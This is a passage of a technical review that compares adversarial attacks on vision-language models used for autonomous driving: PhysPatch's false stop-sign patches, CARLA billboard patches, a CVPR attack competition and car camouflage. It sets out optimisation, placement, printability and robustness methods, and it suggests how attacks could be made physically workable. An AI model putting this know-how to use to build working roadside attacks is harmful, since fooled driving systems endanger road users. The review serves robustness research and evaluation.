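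Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, added faint noise to driving videos instead of a patch, concentrating on road users and moving areas. One of their two surrogates, LanguageBind, extends CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, the type Dolphins uses. Dolphins was still the hardest of their three targets to attack, which adds to the doubt about whether a similar encoder makes transfer easy. On 800 videos from the BDD100K driving dataset, the full attack succeeded on 46.2% with Dolphins, 71% with Video-LLaVA and 84.2% with Qwen2.5-VL. On 85 nuScenes scenes, the rates were 47.1%, 83% and 96.5%.

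Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training on driving data made Dolphins more robust, but their scoring allows a simpler explanation. They counted an attack as successful whenever the descriptions before and after it shared less than half of their words, whether or not the new description was wrong. A model that describes most road scenes in similar phrases would therefore appear robust even if it had misunderstood the scene.

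### Why are these rates so much higher than PhysPatch's?

PhysPatch made the general models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o report a false stop sign in 14.5% and 40.3% of frames, respectively. In a separate experiment, patches transferred between driving models succeeded in 58.3% to 74.3% of frames. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so these rates can't be compared directly.

| | Guo and colleagues | Fernandez and colleagues |
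|---|---|---|
| What the patch was optimised on | Vectors from three public CLIP encoders | Answers from another driving model |
| Pixel budget | 16 of 255 steps | None, any colour allowed |
| Patch size | About 1% of the frame | Under 1% at 10 metres from the crosswalk |
| Target | A stop sign that isn't there | Advice to keep going, or to turn right |
| Scoring | Similarity to a description of the sign, judged by GPT-4o | The share of frames with the unsafe advice |
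| Models | General models, including open ones of 13 to 90 billion parameters | Driving models of 7.5 to 8.8 billion parameters; LeapVAD also calls GPT-4 |
| Scenes | 992 real photographs | Two simulated roads |

Patch size can't explain the gap, because the patches cover similar shares of the frame. Size also had a limited effect when Guo and colleagues varied it on 100 images. Enlarging the patch from 90 by 90 to 150 by 150 pixels, almost three times the area, raised the success rate by 9 points on GPT-4o and by 1 point on Claude Sonnet 4.

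The pixel budget seems a more promising explanation, since one patch is limited to a faint tint and the other can use any colors, but the evidence for it is limited. When Guo and colleagues raised the budget from 16 to 64 steps, success rose by only 3 to 6 points on the four models they tested. They didn't try a fully opaque patch, which could have a larger effect.

PhysPatch did almost as well on a Llama model with 90 billion parameters as on a LLaVA model with 13 billion, so its results don't show that smaller models are easier to fool. Training may matter more than size. The three driving models learned largely from real road scenes and could be less reliable on simulated streets, although they rarely gave the unsafe advice when there was no patch.

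The remaining possible explanations are the target, the scoring and the way each patch was optimised. The stop sign attack requires a model to report a specific object that isn't there, while the crosswalk attack only requires it to miss a pedestrian and give the advice that suits most stretches of road. The highway results show that this difference can't be the whole explanation, because turning right is not ordinary advice on a highway.

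How the patches were optimised may be the most important difference. A patch that has already made one driving model give wrong advice in a scene has an advantage against another model asked the same question about the same scene. PhysPatch optimised its pattern without feedback from any question-answering model. Nobody has tested how large this advantage is. Testing the crosswalk patches on GPT-4o and PhysPatch's patches on Dolphins would be a good way to find out.

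Until then, a carmaker shouldn't treat PhysPatch's lower attack success rates as evidence that a small driving model is safe, or use the higher rates to predict how often an attack would succeed on a large general model.

### A competition with a hidden model

In a competition at CVPR, a computer vision conference, 54 teams tried to fool two driving models at once. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results. Teams could alter the whole of all six camera images in each scene, not just a patch, and add text to the end of the questions. The competition therefore tests whether attacks transfer between driving models, but not whether a patch on a roadside poster would work.

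In the opening phase, teams attacked DriveLM-Agent, a model they knew. The 21 teams that went through received 200 new scenes, and their score became the average of the results on DriveLM-Agent and on a hidden model, which was Dolphins. For each question, the score was

$$(100 - g) \times s \times 0.99^{x}$$

Here *g* is a language model's rating of how correct the answer was, out of 100, *s* is the similarity between the original and altered images, and *x* is the number of characters added to the question. For an answer rated 20, a similarity of 0.92 and five added characters, the score is 80 × 0.92 × 0.951, or about 70.

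The best score was 56.81 in the opening phase and 76.63 in the final one. Five teams with known methods led the official ranking.

| Team | Opening phase | Final phase | Main method in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 52.02 (5th) | 76.63 (1st) | Blurred key objects and printed meaningless characters on every image |
| team_tong | 40.87 (18th) | 75.93 (2nd) | Optimised noise and added short suffixes such as "None." |
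| WZBC_AbeLiuXL | 53.92 (4th) | 71.19 (3rd) | Optimised noise, with more weight on safety questions |
| JNU_AdvML | 56.13 (3rd) | 69.26 (4th) | Optimised noise to disturb the model's internal features |
| team_hymeng | 56.81 (1st) | 60.63 (5th) | Printed short phrases about road hazards on every image |

Success against the known model did not predict the final ranking well. The winner of the opening phase finished fifth, and the team that had been eighteenth finished second. The hidden model wasn't the only reason for these changes, because teams also revised their methods between the phases.

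These scores are not attack success rates, and Zhang and colleagues don't give separate results for the two models. The average still implies some transfer, because even with a perfect 100 on DriveLM-Agent, MR-CAS would have needed at least 53 on Dolphins to average 76.63. But unaltered images would also have earned points whenever a model answered badly, and without a baseline score for those images, we can't tell how many of the 53 points came from the attack. Four teams in the top twenty of both phases scored lower in the final, so the hidden model did not raise every team's score.

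MR-CAS compared optimised characters with random ones, a kind of control missing from the patch studies. On its own substitute model, blurring alone scored 25.4. Adding random characters raised the score to 38.6, and optimising them raised it to 42.2. Random characters therefore accounted for almost four fifths of the total gain over blurring. Meaningful words scored lower than random characters, at 32.9, so the model was probably not following the text as an instruction.

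The runner-up, team_tong, found signs of overfitting. Giving some question types much more weight raised the team's own test score from 65.72 to 84.23 but lowered its official score from 71.25 to 62.37. The team attributes the drop to over-specialising on the known model, though its own test also graded answers differently from the official judge.

The team also ran a test closer to a patch attack, in which it confined the noise to boxes around objects in the scene. Its test score fell from 65.72 to between 47.53 and 50.15. This suggests that much of the success in the competition depended on changing parts of the image that a roadside poster would never cover. However, the test used 20 scenes and faint noise, so a strongly coloured patch might do better.

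## How are a patch's place and shape chosen?

A patch can go anywhere in an image file, and a program that picks positions at random ignores what the image shows there. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues pasted patches meant to pass for stop signs into three street photographs. The patches ended up in the sky in one photograph and on building façades in another. A random position can also fall on a passing lorry, which will have moved by the next frame. A success rate measured on such images includes some attacks that nobody could carry out.

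Searching for the most damaging position doesn't solve this problem. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ten published patches, unchanged, at positions two pixels apart across 50,000 photographs and recorded the answers of ResNet-50, used here as an image classifier. One patch, covering 5% of the image, fooled the classifier in 39% of photographs when placed at a random position. In 84% of photographs, it worked in at least one position.

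The 84% includes every photograph on which at least one of thousands of tries worked, and Kimhi and colleagues did not repeat the search with a plain square. Even when they shrank the patch to 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, some position worked in 69% of photographs. Many of these may be photographs that the classifier only just got right.

They also tested a quicker rule, which places the patch where a segmentation model is most confident there is an object. This raised the success rate from 39% to 46%. The abstract reports gains of 8 to 13 points over random or fixed positions, but the detailed results show gains of only 2 to 7 points over random ones. In a street scene, the rule would often select a pedestrian or a moving car, so attackers may be unable to use the strongest position in the image.

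### How PhysPatch picks a surface

Guo and colleagues first choose a place where a patch would look plausible. A tool called Set-of-Mark divides the driving scene into regions and prints a number on each. GPT-4o receives the original image and the numbered one, and selects the region best suited to a painted advertisement. The prompt specifies a surface that is flat, prominent, unobstructed and seen from the front or side. This step takes about three seconds per image.

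The prompt allows GPT-4o to choose vehicles, especially those parked near the edge of the road, but a single frame can't always show whether a car is parked. It also requires exactly one region, so GPT-4o cannot answer that no surface is suitable. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some scenes may have no suitable surface, but they don't report how many of their 992 frames had none. They say PhysPatch consistently finds feasible places and support this with example images rather than a count or human ratings.

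### How the mask shrinks

The next step turns the chosen region into a mask. PhysPatch finds the region's centre and gives every pixel a value that falls with its distance *r* from that centre:

$$\Phi = e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Guo and colleagues choose the patch's mask using what they call a Gaussian potential field, which gives each pixel a value. The width *σ* controls how quickly the values fall. The mask contains every pixel whose value is at least a threshold *τ*, which starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.002 per round. The mask shrinks as *τ* rises, until it covers no more than 14,400 pixels, or 1% of the frame.

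The loss gives the mask a less regular shape than the shrinking circle or ellipse it would otherwise be. In each round, PhysPatch computes how the loss would change if each pixel belonged more fully to the patch. It raises the field where this would help the attack, but never lowers it. Smoothing then fills holes and removes stray pieces.

On a grid of 5 by 5 cells, with *σ* equal to two cells, the field starts as

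$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.37 & 0.54 & 0.61 & 0.54 & 0.37 \\ 0.54 & 0.78 & 0.88 & 0.78 & 0.54 \\ 0.61 & 0.88 & 1.00 & 0.88 & 0.61 \\ 0.54 & 0.78 & 0.88 & 0.78 & 0.54 \\ 0.37 & 0.54 & 0.61 & 0.54 & 0.37 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradients raise the last cell in the middle row from 0.61 to 0.86, and the cell diagonally above and to the right of the centre from 0.78 to 0.88. The masks below show the starting shape at a threshold of 0.6, then the shape at 0.8, first without those two changes and then with them.

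$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0&0 \\ 0&1&1&1&0 \\ 1&1&1&1&1 \\ 0&1&1&1&0 \\ 0&0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&0&0 \\ 0&1&1&1&0 \\ 0&0&1&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&1&0 \\ 0&1&1&1&1 \\ 0&0&1&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mask starts with 13 cells. At 0.8, it would have 5 cells without the gradients, but it has 7 with them and extends to the right.

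The published algorithm adds the gradient of a loss that the attacker wants to reduce. Followed literally, it would keep the least useful pixels. The colour update has the same problem, so this is probably a sign error in the write-up rather than in the code.

Guo and colleagues describe PhysPatch as jointly optimising location, shape and content, but the gradients can barely change the location. For a single pixel, the gradient with respect to the mask is

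$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_{adv}} \cdot (\delta - I)$$

summed over the three colours. The patch's colours *δ* start out equal to the original image *I* and change only inside the mask. Outside the starting mask, *δ* − *I* is therefore zero, and so is the gradient. The gradients decide which part of the starting area survives, but they can't move the patch to another wall. GPT-4o's choice of region does most to fix the location.

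Guo and colleagues set *σ* to 0.2 without giving a unit. If *σ* is a fraction of the frame's width and height, the mask starts large, as an ellipse about 650 pixels wide and 360 high that covers 13% of the frame. Without gradients, the mask would take about 180 of the 300 rounds to shrink to 1% of the frame. Guo and colleagues say the patch stays within the chosen region, but their algorithm has no listed step that cuts the mask off at the region's edge.

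### What shape and size contribute

To measure the effect of shape, Guo and colleagues replaced the changing mask with a fixed 120-by-120-pixel square in the same place. In a separate test on 100 images, they varied the patch size. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Fixed square, 992 images | Updated mask, 992 images | 90 × 90, 100 images | 120 × 120, 100 images | 150 × 150, 100 images |
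|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | 34.3 | 37.2 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9 | 40.3 | 33 | 36 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.3 | 14.5 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.4 | 21 | 26 | 30 |

The updated mask did better on all four models, by 1.2 to 2.9 points, so its advantage is probably real but small. That advantage may come from the mask's starting size rather than its final shape, because the mask starts out larger than the square and the early rounds can therefore change more pixels. Guo and colleagues could have separated the two effects by testing a circle that shrinks on the same schedule without any gradients, but they report no such test.

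On GPT-4o, the square's success rate was 2.4 points lower, while enlarging the patch added about 1.5 points for every 10 pixels of side length. At that rate, a square of about 136 pixels a side, with 28% more area, would make up the difference. This estimate is rough because a success rate measured on 100 images has a margin of error of about 9 points.

An irregular outline seems not worth the effort for a printed patch unless the surface is too small for a larger square. Someone has to cut the patch out and mount it the right way round, while a rectangle fits an ordinary poster frame. On a digital screen, the outline adds almost no work because the screen can show an ordinary advertisement around it. Zhu and colleagues kept their detector patches rectangular and placed them on trucks in simulation because the flat rear and side panels suit a regular shape.

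### Advertising panels and painted cars

The studies in the CARLA simulator put the patch on an existing surface instead of searching for one. Fernandez and colleagues used a one-square-metre panel on a bus shelter and a two-square-metre billboard beside a highway. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability*, they point out that this makes the attack harder, because the patch has to work from wherever the panel is. Even so, the combined success rates in the comparative study were between 73.5% and 76.0%.

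Neither study tested position separately. In the comparative study, success rates were 4 to 13 points higher on the highway than at the crosswalk. Fernandez and colleagues attribute this to the larger patch and a steadier, more frontal view, but the two scenes also differ in speed and in the advice the attacker wants, so the cause is unclear. The crosswalk scene has a bus across the road from the shelter, so rendering the same patch on the side of the bus, at the same apparent size, would be a simple test of how much position matters.

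Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, covered a whole car instead. They optimised a texture for a 3D car model, training on 6,000 CARLA images taken from eight directions and at two distances. The loss pushes the camouflaged car's vectors away from those of the car in its ordinary paint, in both the vision encoder and the projector of Dolphins. The attack doesn't aim for a particular wrong answer, so the same texture can disrupt answers to different questions.

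| Attack on Dolphins | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| DGA, an earlier patch attack | 28% | 20% | 10% |
| Universal Camouflage Attack | 78% | 56% | 28% |

The camouflage's average success rate is 54%. The random texture serves as a control and scored zero, so unusual paint alone did not produce errors that counted as successes. It did change the wording of the answers a good deal. On text-overlap measures where identical answers score 1, answers about the randomly painted car averaged 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the optimised camouflage.

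Kong and colleagues argue that the camouflage beats whole-image noise because it changes an object the model attends to, while much of the noise falls on unimportant areas. The comparison doesn't establish this, because only the noise had a perturbation budget. The camouflage also covered the entire car, so they had no position to vary.

The camera angles are another reason for caution. The images have pitch angles of 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees, which suggests a camera looking down at the car. A dashboard camera looks almost straight ahead. The attack became weaker as the angle decreased, so Kong and colleagues gave the smallest angle three times the weight of each of the others in training. They also say the attack still works mainly with full access to the model. Painting a car is more work than putting up a poster, but the pattern is visible from every side and travels with the car.

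### Tests that change the position

Two methods provide evidence about position, one on multimodal models and one on detectors. HardPatch attacks the squares of an image that change the model's answer most when blanked. To check whether choosing squares this way helps, Ai and colleagues ran the same optimisation on randomly chosen squares. The table gives the range of scores across four models and three tasks. Each score measures how close the model's answer is to the target, "Unknown".

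| Squares attacked | Scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0.385–0.512 |
| The most sensitive one | 0.626–0.681 |
| Up to two, most sensitive first | 0.704–0.772 |
| Up to four, in random order | 0.672–0.737 |
| Up to four, most sensitive first | 0.803–0.880 |

Choosing the squares by sensitivity raised the score by 0.13 to 0.15 for every model and task. The number of squares also mattered, since four random squares generally did better than the single most sensitive one. Their size mattered much less. When Ai and colleagues divided the image into 81 squares instead of 25, the four attacked squares covered 5% of the image instead of 16%, but scores fell by at most 0.04.

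This is good evidence that position affects multimodal models, but the sensitivity map would be hard to use beside a road. The most sensitive squares differ between models and between images, but a poster stays in one place for every passing car. The map also shows the effect of each square separately, so it can miss squares that matter only in combination.

MAGIC uses three language-model agents to attack the detectors YOLOv5, RT-DETR and YOLOv10. The first writes a prompt for an image generator, asking for a picture that a detector will report as a stop sign but a person will take for abstract art. The second chooses the picture's position and size, using numbered regions as PhysPatch does. The third runs the detector, asks a language model how natural the result looks, and sends failures back for another attempt. On six street images, the full system's average success rate across the three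 detectors ranged from 79% to 91%.

Xing and colleagues tested the second agent on patches from an earlier method, the natural denoising diffusion attack, which generates pictures of stop signs with one feature missing, such as the text. The two strongest kinds of patch succeeded about 44% of the time on average when placed at random, and 48% when the agent chose where to put them. Part of this gain may come from a misprint, because one of the figures for random placement is 3%, while similar patches in the same image scored about 27%. If the 3% should be 30%, the average gain is about 3 percentage points instead of 4.

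Position appears to matter much more in another of their tests. In two of the images, patches refined with the detector's feedback but without the second agent succeeded 45% and 50% of the time. Adding that agent and the check for naturalness raised the rates to 81% and 84%. The agent also sets the patch's size, and the system can redraw the picture between attempts, so position may not account for the whole increase. In an earlier test with nine positions and four sizes, Xing and colleagues found that position mattered little for large patches but a lot for small ones.

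## What makes a patch physically realisable?

A physically realisable patch needs a suitable surface, such as a wall or panel, colours that a printer can reproduce, and detail that a camera can resolve from the road. It also has to keep working when the angle or light changes, when the image blurs, and when an object such as a lamp post hides part of it. Because the printed pattern can't change between frames, the same pattern has to work under all these conditions throughout the vehicle's approach.

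Researchers usually handle these conditions by adding terms to the loss or by varying the images during optimisation. The studies of multimodal models differ widely in how thoroughly they do this.

### Colours a printer can reproduce

Printers can't reproduce every colour in an image file. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) credits Sharif and colleagues with the usual remedy, the non-printability score, which penalises colours far from a list of printable ones. Liang and colleagues calculate it as

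$$L_{nps} = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_m^2}{m}, \qquad d_i = \min_{c \in C}\lVert p_i - c\rVert$$

Here *m* is the number of pixels in the patch, *pᵢ* is the colour of pixel *i*, *C* is the list of printable colours, and *dᵢ* is the distance from *pᵢ* to the nearest colour in *C*. The score is the average of the squared distances.

The score penalises unprintable colours but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the nearest printable colour to pure red (1, 0, 0) is a duller red (0.75, 0.2, 0.2). A patch of pure red scores 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.1425. Liang and colleagues multiply the score by 0.01, so this patch adds only 0.0014 to the loss. If pure red lowered a detector's confidence by 0.002 more than the duller red did, the optimiser would select pure red.

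The score also depends on the list of colours, which is often generic. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured a real printer instead. They were making roof decals to fool vision systems that look down from drones, but the same printing problem applies to roadside posters. They printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4, on a scale where people can just notice a difference of 1. On average, the printed colours were 46% less vivid.

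Shrestha and colleagues then optimised patches in simulation, once with the measured colours and once with a generic set, keeping every other setting the same. Averaged over three runs, the measured colours raised the success rate against DeepLabv3, a segmentation model, from 65.5% to 77.5%. Against CLIPSeg, which uses CLIP to find whatever object a text prompt names, they lowered it from 55.3% to 43.4%. Restricting a patch to printable colours therefore doesn't always weaken it, but it did against CLIPSeg, the model more closely related to multimodal ones. Shrestha and colleagues could not explain the difference by the number or vividness of the available colours.

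*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that printed patches never raised a detector's confidence in a false stop sign above the threshold of 0.5. It attributes this failure to the narrow range of colours that the non-printability score allows. That explanation may be right, but the results above show that a limited range of colours doesn't always make an attack fail.

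Fernandez and colleagues did not use the score in their CARLA studies. They kept every pixel between 0 and 255 and wrote that this guarantees compatibility with standard printers. But every ordinary image file meets that condition, including files full of colours that no printer can produce. Leaving out the score matters less for a digital billboard, which can show most of the colours in an image file.

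### Detail that reaches the camera

Fine detail is hard to print and disappears at a distance, so researchers also penalise total variation, the difference between neighbouring pixels. Liang and colleagues use

$$L_{tv} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(|p_{i,j}-p_{i+1,j}| + |p_{i,j}-p_{i,j+1}|\right)$$

where *N* is the number of differences. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has five jumps, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has only one, so the second row costs a fifth as much.

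Printing can smooth a pattern without any such penalty. *DOEPatch* (2023) found that a patch had lower total variation when printed on a T-shirt than in its image file, and attributed the difference to colours that the printer couldn't reproduce accurately.

Total variation doesn't take the viewing distance into account, although distance determines how much detail the camera can resolve. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces frames 1,920 pixels wide. A panel that faces the camera, *w* metres wide and *d* metres ahead, then spans

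$$n = \frac{960\,w}{d}$$

pixels. Squeezing the frame to the 336-pixel width that Dolphins uses multiplies *n* by 0.175. Each visual token covers 14 pixels. The table gives the width of a one-metre panel, the size of the one on the bus shelter in the CARLA studies.

| Distance | Pixels in the full frame | Pixels after resizing | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 192 | 34 | 2.4 |
| 10 m | 96 | 17 | 1.2 |
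| 20 m | 48 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 25 m | 38 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 30 m | 32 | 6 | 0.4 |

The field of view is assumed, but the panel's width of 96 pixels at 10 m is 5% of the frame's width, which is within the 5% to 7% range that Fernandez and colleagues report. Resizing shrinks the height less than the width because the frame is wider than it is tall. After resizing, the panel is about 30 pixels high at 10 m and about 10 pixels high at 30 m.

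Very little of the pattern is left at these sizes. The patch file contains 786,432 numbers, but at 10 m only about 1,500 of the numbers Dolphins receives depend on the patch, and at 30 m fewer than 200 do.

If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, each pixel that Dolphins receives from a patch 10 m away combines about 520 of the patch's pixels. Random noise would mostly cancel out. Even full-range noise would vary by only about 3 brightness steps out of 255, so a random control patch would look almost the same as a plain grey one. The search's small random changes to the patch would also shrink, to about one step each, if the published setting of 0.1 refers to a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore somewhat surprising that the search worked as well as it did.

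Fernandez and colleagues' comparative study reports that the attacks failed at 30 m and beyond, and closer than 5 m, because of the patch's size or distortion. The failure at 30 m is plausible because the panel is less than half a token wide at that distance. However, on OmniDrive at the crosswalk, the attack still succeeded in 82% to 91% of frames between 10 and 25 m, and the panel appears only a sixth narrower at 30 m than at 25 m. Loss of detail alone should cause a more gradual decline.

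The highway billboard also gives reason to doubt that size explains everything. It is two metres wide and one metre high, so at 30 m it covers as much of the frame as the bus shelter panel does at 21 m, where the attack still worked. The attack may fail at close range simply because a panel 4 m to the side of the camera leaves a 90-degree field of view when it is still 4 m ahead.

Shrestha and colleagues also found that distance mattered a great deal in their simulation. With the camera almost directly overhead, the attack's success rate against one segmentation model fell from 69.1% at altitudes of 19 to 30 m to 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. They too penalised total variation, and they blurred the patch during optimisation to match the detail a camera could resolve from a chosen altitude. The same approach would suit a roadside patch, with the blur set for the distance at which a car has to decide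 whether to brake.

### Angle, light, blur and occlusion

Expectation over transformation makes a patch less dependent on one exact view. Instead of minimising the loss *L* for a single image, the optimiser minimises its average over random transformations *T* of the patch *δ*, such as shifts, rotations and changes in brightness. In practice it averages over *K* samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[L(\delta, T)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\delta, T_k)$$

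Fernandez and colleagues used five samples per candidate patch and much narrower transformation ranges than Guo and colleagues list for PhysPatch. The result depends on which transformations the researchers include.

| Change | CARLA studies | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 5 pixels in any direction | Up to a tenth of the frame (160 pixels across, 90 down) |
| Rotation | None | Up to 20 degrees either way |
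| Size | None | 0.25 to 1.25 times the original |
| Brightness | 0.9 to 1.1 times the original | Up to 0.1 up or down |
| Contrast | Shifts of up to 0.05 | 0.8 to 1.2 times the original |
| Loss of fine detail | None | Keeps the lowest 40% of frequencies |
| Occlusion | None | Drops parts of the image with 10% probability |
| Camera noise | None | Up to 16 steps of 255 |

A shift of 5 pixels is far smaller than the shifts a moving car produces. Suppose the panel stands 4 m to the side of a car travelling at 30 km/h. In the half second between two of the frames that Fernandez and colleagues sampled, the car moves about 4 m. As the car goes from 14 m to 10 m away from the panel, the panel moves about 110 pixels across the frame. Resizing reduces a horizontal shift of 5 pixels to less than one pixel.

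The simulated approach did include these larger changes, because CARLA rendered the panel from every position along the road. The patches evidently still worked under many of them, but the transformations used in training can't explain why. Fernandez and colleagues don't say whether they optimised the patches on frames from several distances.

PhysPatch trains with the patch at 0.25 to 1.25 times its size in the original photograph. If the photograph was taken 20 m from the patch, these scales correspond to distances of 80 m and 16 m. The training therefore covers distances much greater than the photograph's but only slightly shorter ones, and in this example it omits the last 16 m, which matter most for braking.

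Neither list includes viewing the panel from the side. Rotating an image by 20 degrees tilts the panel but doesn't make one side look shorter. If the one-metre panel stood parallel to the road, 4 m to the side, it would span about 38 pixels instead of 96 at 10 m, and 4 instead of 32 at 30 m. A perspective transformation (homography) would simulate this effect.

Both methods use narrow brightness ranges. A camera's automatic exposure compensates when the whole scene gets brighter or darker, but not when only the panel does. A poster in the shade beside a sunlit road, or a lit billboard at night, can differ from its surroundings by far more than 10%. Light may still matter less than position. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, attack success varied only between 10.8% and 17.4% from morning to evening, although they simulated only clear weather.

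Motion blur is probably a minor problem at city speeds. During a 10-millisecond exposure, a car at 30 km/h moves 8 cm. At a distance of 10 m, this blurs the panel in the example over about 3 pixels of the full frame, or half a pixel after resizing. Longer exposures at night would blur it more.

PhysPatch tests for occlusion with 10% dropout, which may be too easy. If the dropout removes scattered pixels, most of each shape in the patch stays visible, whereas a lamp post or a passing van would hide one whole side of the patch.

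Averaging also hides where a patch fails. A patch with a loss of 0.2 in sunlight and 0.8 in shade has the same average loss as one with 0.5 in both. A defender can't learn which conditions are dangerous from a study that reports only the average success rate.

### One pattern for a whole approach

In their main test, Guo and colleagues made a new patch for each of the 992 frames, which is easier than making one that works in many frames. They did not measure the difference, but Shrestha and colleagues measured it on SegFormer, a segmentation model, with full access to its weights. Their test used 24 simulated images, with patches of the same size in the same place. The last column gives the share of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch that the model no longer labelled as vehicle.

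| Patch | Success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One for all images, printable colours | 41.7% | 3.0% |
| One for all images, any colours | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| One for each image, printable colours | 100% | 26.2% |
| One for each image, any colours | 100% | 47.0% |

Requiring one patch to work on every image weakened the attack far more than restricting the patch's colours did. The single-image patches were also made without the random transformations, so the number of images doesn't account for all of the difference. The exact figures may not apply to multimodal models, but they suggest that PhysPatch's 40.3% on GPT-4o would fall if the same patch had to work throughout several seconds of driving.

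This would be easy to test, because each nuScenes scene is a 20-second recording and Guo and colleagues used only its first frame. They could have kept the patch from that frame, redrawn it on the same wall in the later frames, and counted how often the model still reported a stop sign.

The CARLA studies are more realistic in this respect. Fernandez and colleagues used one fixed patch for all the frames of a scene. However, every approach followed the same simulated road, so the patches had to work in only one place.

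### What "physical" means in these studies

All three groups describe their patches as physical or physically realisable, but most existed only as image files. Liang and colleagues state that "physical" refers to "the threat model rather than the evaluation medium".

Fernandez and colleagues rendered their patches as textures on simulated panels in CARLA, which reproduces perspective and some lighting, but they never printed the patches or captured them with a real camera. In the comparative study, they cite two earlier papers as evidence that weaknesses found in simulation reliably transfer to physical systems. They also describe closed-course tests with real displays as critical future work.

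The drone study shows why a simulated result needs such a test. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. Of the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of distances, none showed a successful attack. With no successes in *n* trials, the highest success rate still compatible with the data, at 95% confidence, is

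$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 13.3% for 21 trials. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the test could not show whether printing had weakened the patch. Shrestha and colleagues point this out themselves.

### Why PhysPatch's pixel budget is hard to print

In the main digital test, Guo and colleagues kept every pixel of the patch within 16 brightness levels of the scene behind it. Where a brick wall has a brightness of 140, for example, the patch can only have values from 124 to 156. The patch therefore looks like a faint tint, with the bricks still visible through it.

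A print is opaque, so it would have to include a picture of the bricks. This might work fairly well on a matte wall in even light, because the ink and the wall would get brighter and darker together. But the print also contains the shadows that were on the wall when the attacker photographed it. If the sunlit part of the wall has a brightness of 200 and the shaded part 100, some printed pixels will differ from the wall around them by 100 once the shadow moves, which is six times the limit. On a shop window or a parked car, the reflections change whenever the camera moves.

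Transparent film would not work because it can only darken what is behind it, and the patch has to make some pixels brighter.

The printer's errors could also exceed the limit. Brightening mid-grey by 16 steps changes it by about 6 on the scale that Shrestha and colleagues used, and their printer's median error was 14.4. The error for a grey wall would be smaller, because their chart contained many vivid colours, which printers reproduce worst. Even so, an attacker would need to calibrate the printer carefully to reproduce a tint this faint.

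Printing might also weaken the tint. PhysPatch's results with different limits give a rough idea of how much this would lower the success rate. On 100 images, the success rate on GPT-4o was 36% with a limit of 16 steps, 31% with 8 and 18% with 4. On Claude Sonnet 4, it was 14%, 11% and 4%. Guo and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each limit, so a patch made for 16 steps that then faded to 4 would probably do worse than one optimised for 4.

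This limit is meant to make the patch hard to notice, but an attacker doesn't have to follow it, since an advertisement can be brightly coloured. But a colourful poster is a different attack from the one in PhysPatch's main test, so the main results can't be used to predict how well it would work.

### PhysPatch's printed test

Guo and colleagues also tested printed patches in ten real scenes on residential and ordinary roads, with varied lighting and viewpoints. They added the non-printability score and total variation to the loss, printed the patches on an Epson L18050 and photographed them with an Honor 80 phone. The tests did not involve a moving vehicle.

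The paper doesn't state whether the printed patches kept the limit of 16 steps. If they did, the prints had to reproduce the background closely enough for a faint tint to survive. Otherwise, the printed test used a stronger and more visible patch than the main test.

The table compares how many times the patches succeeded when pasted into image files and when printed. The ranges are exact 95% confidence intervals.

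| Model | Pasted into image files | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | 5 of 10 (19–81%) | 3 of 10 (7–65%) |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 (19–81%) | 2 of 10 (3–56%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 (3–56%) | 1 of 10 (0–45%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 (7–65%) | 2 of 10 (3–56%) |

Printing lowered the number of successes on all four models, and the total fell from 15 to 8. A drop is expected, but ten scenes are too few to measure its size. On GPT-4o, the fall from 5 to 2 could be just three scenes changing from success to failure. If printing made no difference and three scenes changed by chance, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. The four models also aren't independent tests, because they all received the same ten scenes.

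The comparison with other methods is just as uncertain. FOA-Attack's successes fell from 4 to 1 on GPT-4o and from 3 to 1 on Llama, and its printed patches never worked on Claude or Gemini. PhysPatch did better on every model, but only by one or two scenes.

The IAP patches never succeeded, whether pasted or printed, so adding an object to the scene was not enough to make the models report the target. That makes IAP a rough control for distraction, but it doesn't show what effect a faint, unoptimised printed picture of the target would have had.

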